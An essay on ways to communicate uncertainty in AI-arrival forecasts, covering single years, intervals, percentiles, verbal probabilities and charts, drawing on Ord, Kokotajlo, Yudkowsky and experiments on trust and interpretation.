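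The authors had good reason to write about 2027 but less reason to put the year in the title. Newspapers repeat the year whenever they name *AI 2027*, but they almost never repeat the footnote. When the scenario was published, the MIRI reviewer, who was sympathetic to it, wanted a more visible warning that it might look too fast. A later year would have reduced the risk of early embarrassment, but people could have misread "AI 2030" in the same way. In 2026 the group called its next scenario *AI 2040*.

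## How can a forecaster convey wide uncertainty without naming a single date?

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project corrected newspapers that had printed specific years, repeating that it "cannot confidently predict a specific year". A forecaster who wants to avoid this can publish a range, a few probabilities, a chart or a phrase, but people misread those too. Researchers have tested several of these formats on climate forecasts, hurricanes and official statistics. None of the experiments below dealt with AI, so their results apply only partly to AI forecasts.

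### What people hear when they hear a year

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues against naming a single year. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts was about four years away, and Ord says almost everyone would understand "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years". But Kokotajlo saw a 10% chance that it would arrive within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. Ord thinks most people take a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened, though academics may hope they will take it as a median.

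Ord imagines Kokotajlo explaining his whole probability distribution to a smart policy maker. She would conclude that he has no idea when the milestone will arrive, that it could be next year or six presidential terms away, and that there is a one-in-five chance it falls outside that range. Ord considers this a pretty good summary and prefers it to "4 years", though it undersells what Kokotajlo knows.

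Ord forecasts when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126. Someone with this distribution can truthfully say that the world may be transformed within a few years, and also that the change is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than a few. Ord suspects that a substantial part of the disagreement about AI dates comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions.

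Ord also shows how one well-chosen probability can be more useful than a median. He wondered whether he still had time to write another book, which would take about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

Several readers doubted that giving a distribution helps with ordinary audiences. One wrote that most of his friends couldn't use one without a long explanation. When he told people that it could well happen between 2030 and 2040, they found this pathetically vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

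That sentence is easy to follow, but it covers very different forecasts. Kokotajlo gave his milestone about a 39% chance of arriving before 2030, which is much more than "can't rule out". The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave theirs about a 20% chance by 2039, so "probably" would be wrong for them. Part of the gap exists because the forecasts are about different milestones, which the sentence doesn't mention.

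### One forecast in seven formats

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, list precise values, ranges and phrases as ways to express uncertainty. Forecasts of dates can use a few other formats too. This table puts Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast into each format. The quartiles are estimates from his published probabilities, and the wording and scenarios are illustrations.

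| Format | The forecast in that format | What it hides | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single year | 2030 | All the uncertainty | By the number of years it missed |
| Interval | 80% between 2027 and some point after 2050 | Which dates inside are likely | With the interval score, once both ends are dates |
| Three percentiles | 25% by late 2028, 50% by the end of 2030, 75% by 2036 | The shape between them and the far tail | Each percentile separately |
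| Probabilities at set dates | 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033, 76% by January 2037 | Timing within each period | At each date, as it passes |
| Plotted curve | The full distribution | Very little, if people can read it | With any rule for distributions |
| Words | "Quite possible by 2029, likely by the mid-2030s" | The probabilities | Only if the words have agreed meanings |
| Scenarios | One story each for 2028, 2031 and 2045 | How likely each story is | Only if each has a probability |

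The three percentiles are much clearer than the 80% interval. Half of Kokotajlo's probability falls between late 2028 and 2036, a span of about eight years, while his 80% interval is more than 23 years wide and has no definite end. The quartiles also leave out the far tail, where forecasters have the least evidence. Giving five percentiles would include the far tail again, by adding the 10th in 2027 and the 90th after 2050.

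A commenter on Ord's essay recommended this format because American universities already publish the range covering the middle half of their students' admission-test scores, and applicants and their parents seem to understand it. The man with the napkin replied that three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people even further, though neither of them had tested this.

Giving the probability that a milestone will arrive by set dates helps people who have to act by those dates. An official who will leave office in January 2029 can see that Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance of the milestone arriving before then, without knowing what a percentile is. Journalists can also compare the probability for the same date from one forecast to the next, whereas a median drifts as time passes.

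But dividing time into blocks tempts people to plan only for the most probable one. Kokotajlo gives the next presidential term the highest probability, 35%, and Ord warns that it would be a mistake to plan only for that term. On that forecast, the plan has a 65% chance of covering the wrong period. Each block's probability also depends on where the forecaster draws the lines.

Scenarios show what an early or late arrival would involve, which a list of probabilities can't. AI 2027 became well known because it told a story. A set of stories could spread attention over several dates, but people may assume that the stories are equally likely, or that the most vivid one is the forecast. The forecaster can prevent this by saying how much probability each story represents. For Kokotajlo's forecast, a 2028 story would represent the 28% chance of arrival before January 2029, a 2031 story the next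 35%, and a 2045 story the remaining 37%, which includes the chance that the milestone never arrives.

Percentiles and probabilities at set dates describe the same curve, but a forecast can depend heavily on which of them the forecaster works out first. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median predicted wait for automating every task was 20 years when the question asked for a year and 40 years when it asked for a probability.

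A forecaster can check whether her forecast changes when she is asked for a probability instead of a year. Suppose she names 2035 as her median, and a week later, without looking at her notes, gives a 35% chance of arrival by 2035. These forecasts are inconsistent, because a median of 2035 implies a 50% chance by then, and she should settle on one before publishing either. If she can't decide, she can say so, because the gap shows how unsure she is of the numbers.

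A forecaster should also say whether her forecast takes other people's opinions into account, because two people could publish identical intervals and mean different things by them. One commenter on Ord's essay usually publishes probabilities close to what his own reasoning implies, so that forecasters don't defer to one another in a circle. When he does take others' views into account, his distribution becomes a bit wider and its median later.

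### Scoring an interval without a central date

Someone who publishes only an interval can still be held to it. The *interval score* charges a forecaster for the width of the interval and adds a penalty if the date falls outside. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten points for each year by which it missed:

interval score = width in years + 10 × years by which the date falls outside

(The ten is 2 divided by the 20% chance of a miss. For a 50% interval it would be 4.) A lower score is better. Compare a forecaster whose 80% interval runs from 2027 to 2050 with one whose interval runs from 2029 to 2033:

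| Arrival | 2027 to 2050 | 2029 to 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 23 | 4 |
| 2040 | 23 | 4 + 10 × 7 = 74 |

The narrow forecast does far better than the wide one if the milestone arrives in 2031 and far worse if it arrives in 2040, and neither forecaster had to name a median.

Under this score, a forecaster gets her best expected result by putting the ends of her interval at her true 10th and 90th percentiles. Suppose she moves the upper end one year later. She loses one point for the extra width whatever happens, but avoids losing ten points if the milestone arrives after the new end. The move therefore improves her expected score only if she gives those later dates more than a 10% chance, so the best upper end is her 90th percentile. The same argument puts the lower end at her 10th.

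Readers can sometimes tell which of two intervals will score better before the milestone arrives. If the milestone comes 1.9 years after the narrow interval ends, the narrow forecast incurs a penalty of 19 points, which brings its score to 23, the same as the wide forecast's. So if the milestone hasn't arrived by late 2034, the wide forecast will score better whenever it does arrive, because any penalty the wide forecast incurs after 2050 will also be added to the narrow one's.

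One result is weak evidence of who was right, though. By Kokotajlo's early-2026 numbers, the narrow interval had about a 60% chance of getting the better score, but it would still do worse on average because it would score so badly when it missed. A forecaster who cares about winning a single comparison might be tempted to publish too narrow an interval.

The interval score also requires a date at each end, so it can't be calculated for an answer like "some point after 2050." A distant upper date can dominate the score. A comment on Ord's essay gives Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence as 2027 to 2195, which would give him a penalty of 168 points even if superintelligence arrived in the year he considers most likely. Scoring the interval between his quartiles would avoid most of this problem.

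### How people fill in a range

A range of dates doesn't show which dates in it are more likely, so people have to guess. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how people interpret numerical ranges. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes how participants saw a range and had to decide whether all values in it were equally likely, the middle ones were more likely, or the extremes were. Without further clues, people split fairly evenly between the first two answers, and a few chose the extremes.

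A typical AI forecast has a hump in the near years and a long tail, unlike any of those shapes. Kokotajlo, for example, gave an 80% chance to the period from 2027 to 2050. A reader who assumes that every year in it is equally likely will work out about a 31% chance of arrival by January 2033, and one who pictures a bell curve will get about 27%. Kokotajlo's own figure was 63%. An interval published alone can therefore make arrival in the near future seem about half as likely as the forecaster thinks it is, which is a strong reason to give a median or a few probabilities with it.

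In the experiments, adding a best estimate led more people to think the middle values were likelier, and simple graphs made people's interpretations more similar. But a best estimate also makes people more likely to picture a bell curve, which is still the wrong shape for AI dates. *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* likewise found that people assumed roughly a bell curve when they saw a plotted range. For a lopsided forecast, quartiles would be safer than a best estimate, because the distances between them show the skew.

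Skill with numbers doesn't clearly help people interpret a range correctly. Dieckmann and colleagues found that more numerate people were more likely to see a range as a rough bell curve. But in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, highly numerate participants tended more to assume that the values in the interval were about equally likely, even though their estimates were more accurate overall.

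When given a range, some people take one end of it as the true value. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an early experiment in which people read that a chemical in drinking water would most likely give cancer to 1 person in a million, but that the risk could be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half thought the highest number was correct.

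The value people choose from a range may depend on what they already believe. In two studies, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017, *Seeing What You Want to See*) found that participants' motivations and worldviews affected how they interpreted an ambiguous range, even after the researchers controlled for numeracy and general reasoning ability. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. Ord expects the same from government ministers, who may hear a wide range of dates and choose whichever is convenient. The finding probably applies well to AI forecasts, because AI has committed enthusiasts and sceptics.

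A wide interval can also make the forecaster look ignorant. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues showed people forecasts from two imaginary teams of climate scientists. One team predicted warming of 1.1°C to 6.4°C, and the other predicted 2.2°C to 5.4°C. The first range contains the second, so it is at least as likely to be right.

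Most participants thought the narrow forecast conveyed more certainty, which is a reasonable reading of the question. But when the researchers asked which forecast was more likely or more certain to be *correct*, only about 40% chose the wide one. The participants were 923 students and online workers, not a cross-section of the public. Still, the result suggests that an AI forecaster who honestly gives a wide range, such as 2027 to 2050, may look less informed than one who gives 2029 to 2033, even to people who want to know which is more likely to be right.

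### Words for probabilities

A forecaster can use words such as "likely" instead of numbers, and some organisations have tried to give these words fixed meanings. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66 to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority, and 60 to 90% for NATO. Kokotajlo's 63% chance of arrival by January 2033 would count as "likely" under NATO's definition but not under the other two.

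Official definitions of probability phrases help only if people know them. *Verbal probabilities* compared people's own interpretations of seven phrases with the guidelines of the US intelligence agencies. The match was almost perfect for "roughly even chance" and poorer for "likely" and "unlikely". People also gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the guidelines do, and "almost certainly" a lower one.

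*Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites research showing that people interpret a phrase as meaning a higher probability when it describes a severe outcome. The paper itself compared six ways to present uncertainty, including the IPCC's words for probability. Participants complained that the words gave too little detail and were open to misinterpretation, but some saw value in them and suggested printing the numbers alongside. Earlier studies of the IPCC's scale had found that adding the numbers improves understanding.

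This problem may be worse for AI, because an "unlikely" catastrophe may sound more probable than an "unlikely" product delay, even if the forecaster gives both a 20% chance. A reader of the AI Futures Project's correction suggested that the project adopt a standard vocabulary for probabilities. That would help people compare its statements over time, but the experiments suggest that the numbers should stay next to the words.

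### Cones, fans and dots

A chart can show a whole distribution, but people may misread its most noticeable feature. The US National Hurricane Center draws a "cone of uncertainty" that starts at the storm and widens along its predicted path. Forecasters base the cone's width on forecast errors from the previous five years, so that the storm's centre should stay inside about two-thirds of the time. The cone widens because the path becomes harder to predict, and it doesn't show the storm's size.

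*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) describes an earlier comparison of five charts of the same hurricane forecasts. Three were versions of the cone, one showed only the average path, and one showed a bundle of possible paths. People who saw a cone thought a place on the central path would suffer more damage if the storm reached it later, while those who saw the bundle thought it would suffer less. Cone viewers were also more likely to say the chart showed the hurricane growing.

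Padilla and colleagues then showed about 180 students either a cone or a bundle of paths. They asked some to judge how large the storm would be when it hit an oil rig, and others how strong its winds would be. Students could mistake the cone for information about the storm's size. Those who saw the bundle made judgements that fitted the underlying probabilities better, but they gave too much weight to a single path when judging the danger at a particular point.

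The closest equivalent in AI forecasting is a chart of future time horizons with a band that widens over the years. Economists call this a *fan chart*, and the Bank of England made it familiar with its inflation forecasts. Readers could mistake the widening band for faster progress, when it shows only that the forecaster is less sure. The hurricane studies give a reason to worry about this but don't show that it happens, because readers can easily mistake uncertainty for the size of the storm on a map and may not make a similar mistake with a graph.

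Kokotajlo's distribution could also be drawn as 25 dots, each standing for one equally likely future. Seven dots would fall before January 2029, nine in the next presidential term, three in the one after that, and six later or never. Anyone can count them, and no dot marks the median. The findings about single hurricane paths suggest that readers could still give a dot in 2027 more attention than its 4% chance deserves.

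### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Forecasters may name a single year because they fear a range will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group saw a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.5 for the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance.

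Across the four online experiments combined, adding a range reduced trust in the numbers by a small but real amount, about 0.15 of a standard deviation. Adding a vague sentence reduced it by 0.55 of a standard deviation. Ranges barely affected trust in the people who produced the numbers. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with or without the range 3.7 to 4.1%, and the range made no detectable difference to trust.

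One of these experiments is directly relevant to whether a forecaster should leave out the central date. Van der Bles and colleagues told people that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. This didn't significantly lower trust compared with giving 116,000 alone, but giving only the range lowered it by about half a point. However, "116,000 (±99,000)" also lowered trust by about half a point, although it includes the estimate and the same range. In a later experiment about migration, the ± format did no significant harm. Leaving out the central number may therefore have lowered trust somewhat, but the evidence is mixed.

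These findings concerned facts about the present, which people might expect an official to know, so forecasts could be different. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed 2,309 people in the UK an estimate of either current or future COVID-19 deaths. The estimate came alone, with a numerical range, or with a vague statement that it was uncertain. The range had little effect on trust in either case, while the vague statement could reduce trust in both the numbers and their source.

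That is the most relevant evidence for AI forecasters, and it favours "80% between 2027 and 2050" over "nobody really knows". But another study that Kerr and colleagues cite found that people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number. The ranges in these experiments were also much narrower than those for AI. In Kerr and colleagues' larger first study, the estimate that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care came with a range of 10 to 34%, so the top was about three times the bottom. Kokotajlo's longest plausible wait was at least 25 times his shortest. People might still trust official statisticians who give the first kind of range but conclude that a forecaster who gives the second kind knows nothing.

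### Refusing to name a year

A forecaster can also decline to publish any probabilities. Yudkowsky did this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented dialogue, where he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions, and that he would then rely on those probabilities instead. He also thought that AI dates were bad for people's mental health, and that others might cope with them less well than he could.

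His main argument is that people rarely get the timing of a new technology right until it is about two years away, and often not even then. He writes that two years before the first aeroplane flight and the first nuclear weapons, some people said these were 50 years off. A date for AGI depends on how much computing power will be available, how fast researchers' knowledge improves, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Even with a good graph of available computing power, a forecaster who doesn't know the other two can't work out the date.

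Yudkowsky doesn't think a wide distribution is enough. OpenPhil points out that its report covers many ways it could be wrong and gives several alternative estimates. Yudkowsky answers that a long, careful report full of alternative calculations will probably make people trust it more, when they should discard the whole model. He advises adopting plans that need no more than two years' warning.

He also doesn't accept that a wider distribution is always more modest. A forecaster whose median for AGI was 50,000 years away would have an enormously wide distribution, but she would also be about 99% sure that AGI wouldn't arrive in the next thousand years, which is a very confident claim. The same applies, more mildly, to Ord's forecast, which is extremely wide but gives transformative AI only a 10% chance of arriving within three years. Anyone who thinks the evidence points to a sooner arrival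 could reasonably call that overconfident.

These are good reasons to distrust precise AI dates, but forecasters still need probabilities. OpenPhil asks whether Yudkowsky's unstated distribution also has a median. He concedes that he must have one or be acting incoherently. If he chooses or avoids projects that will be worthwhile only if AGI is at least ten years away, he is already acting on a probability. Keeping it unstated makes it harder for anyone, including him, to notice a mistake in it.

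Without numbers, nobody can show that Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong, which was Jotto999's complaint in the 2022 dispute over Metaculus. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors* notes that Yudkowsky offered few numbers, though he did accept even odds on 2030 in a bet that wasn't entirely serious. Cotra's 2020 report, which he was attacking, gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. A later essay on the same blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Because Cotra published numbers, critics can measure how wrong she was. If transformative AI arrives by 2031, for example, she will have given that outcome a 10% chance, which is 3.3 bits of surprisal. Yudkowsky's remark that his median seemed to fall "well before 2050" gives no figure to compare with hers.

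Yudkowsky thinks that people with a sound model should be able to make bold predictions about the near future. In his own, he suspected that scaling up GPT-3's exact design with the training methods of the time would produce something not much better than he imagined GPT-4 would be. A prediction like this can expose a bad theory without giving a date for AGI. But AI companies have since changed both their designs and their training methods, so his supporters could argue that the prediction hasn't been tested.

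A forecaster may fear that publishing her dates will distress people, or that others will defer to them too much. She could instead write down probabilities for a few fixed dates, give a sealed copy to somebody she trusts, and open the record once each date has passed. Nobody could misquote a year from it in the meantime, and she would still have made a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.
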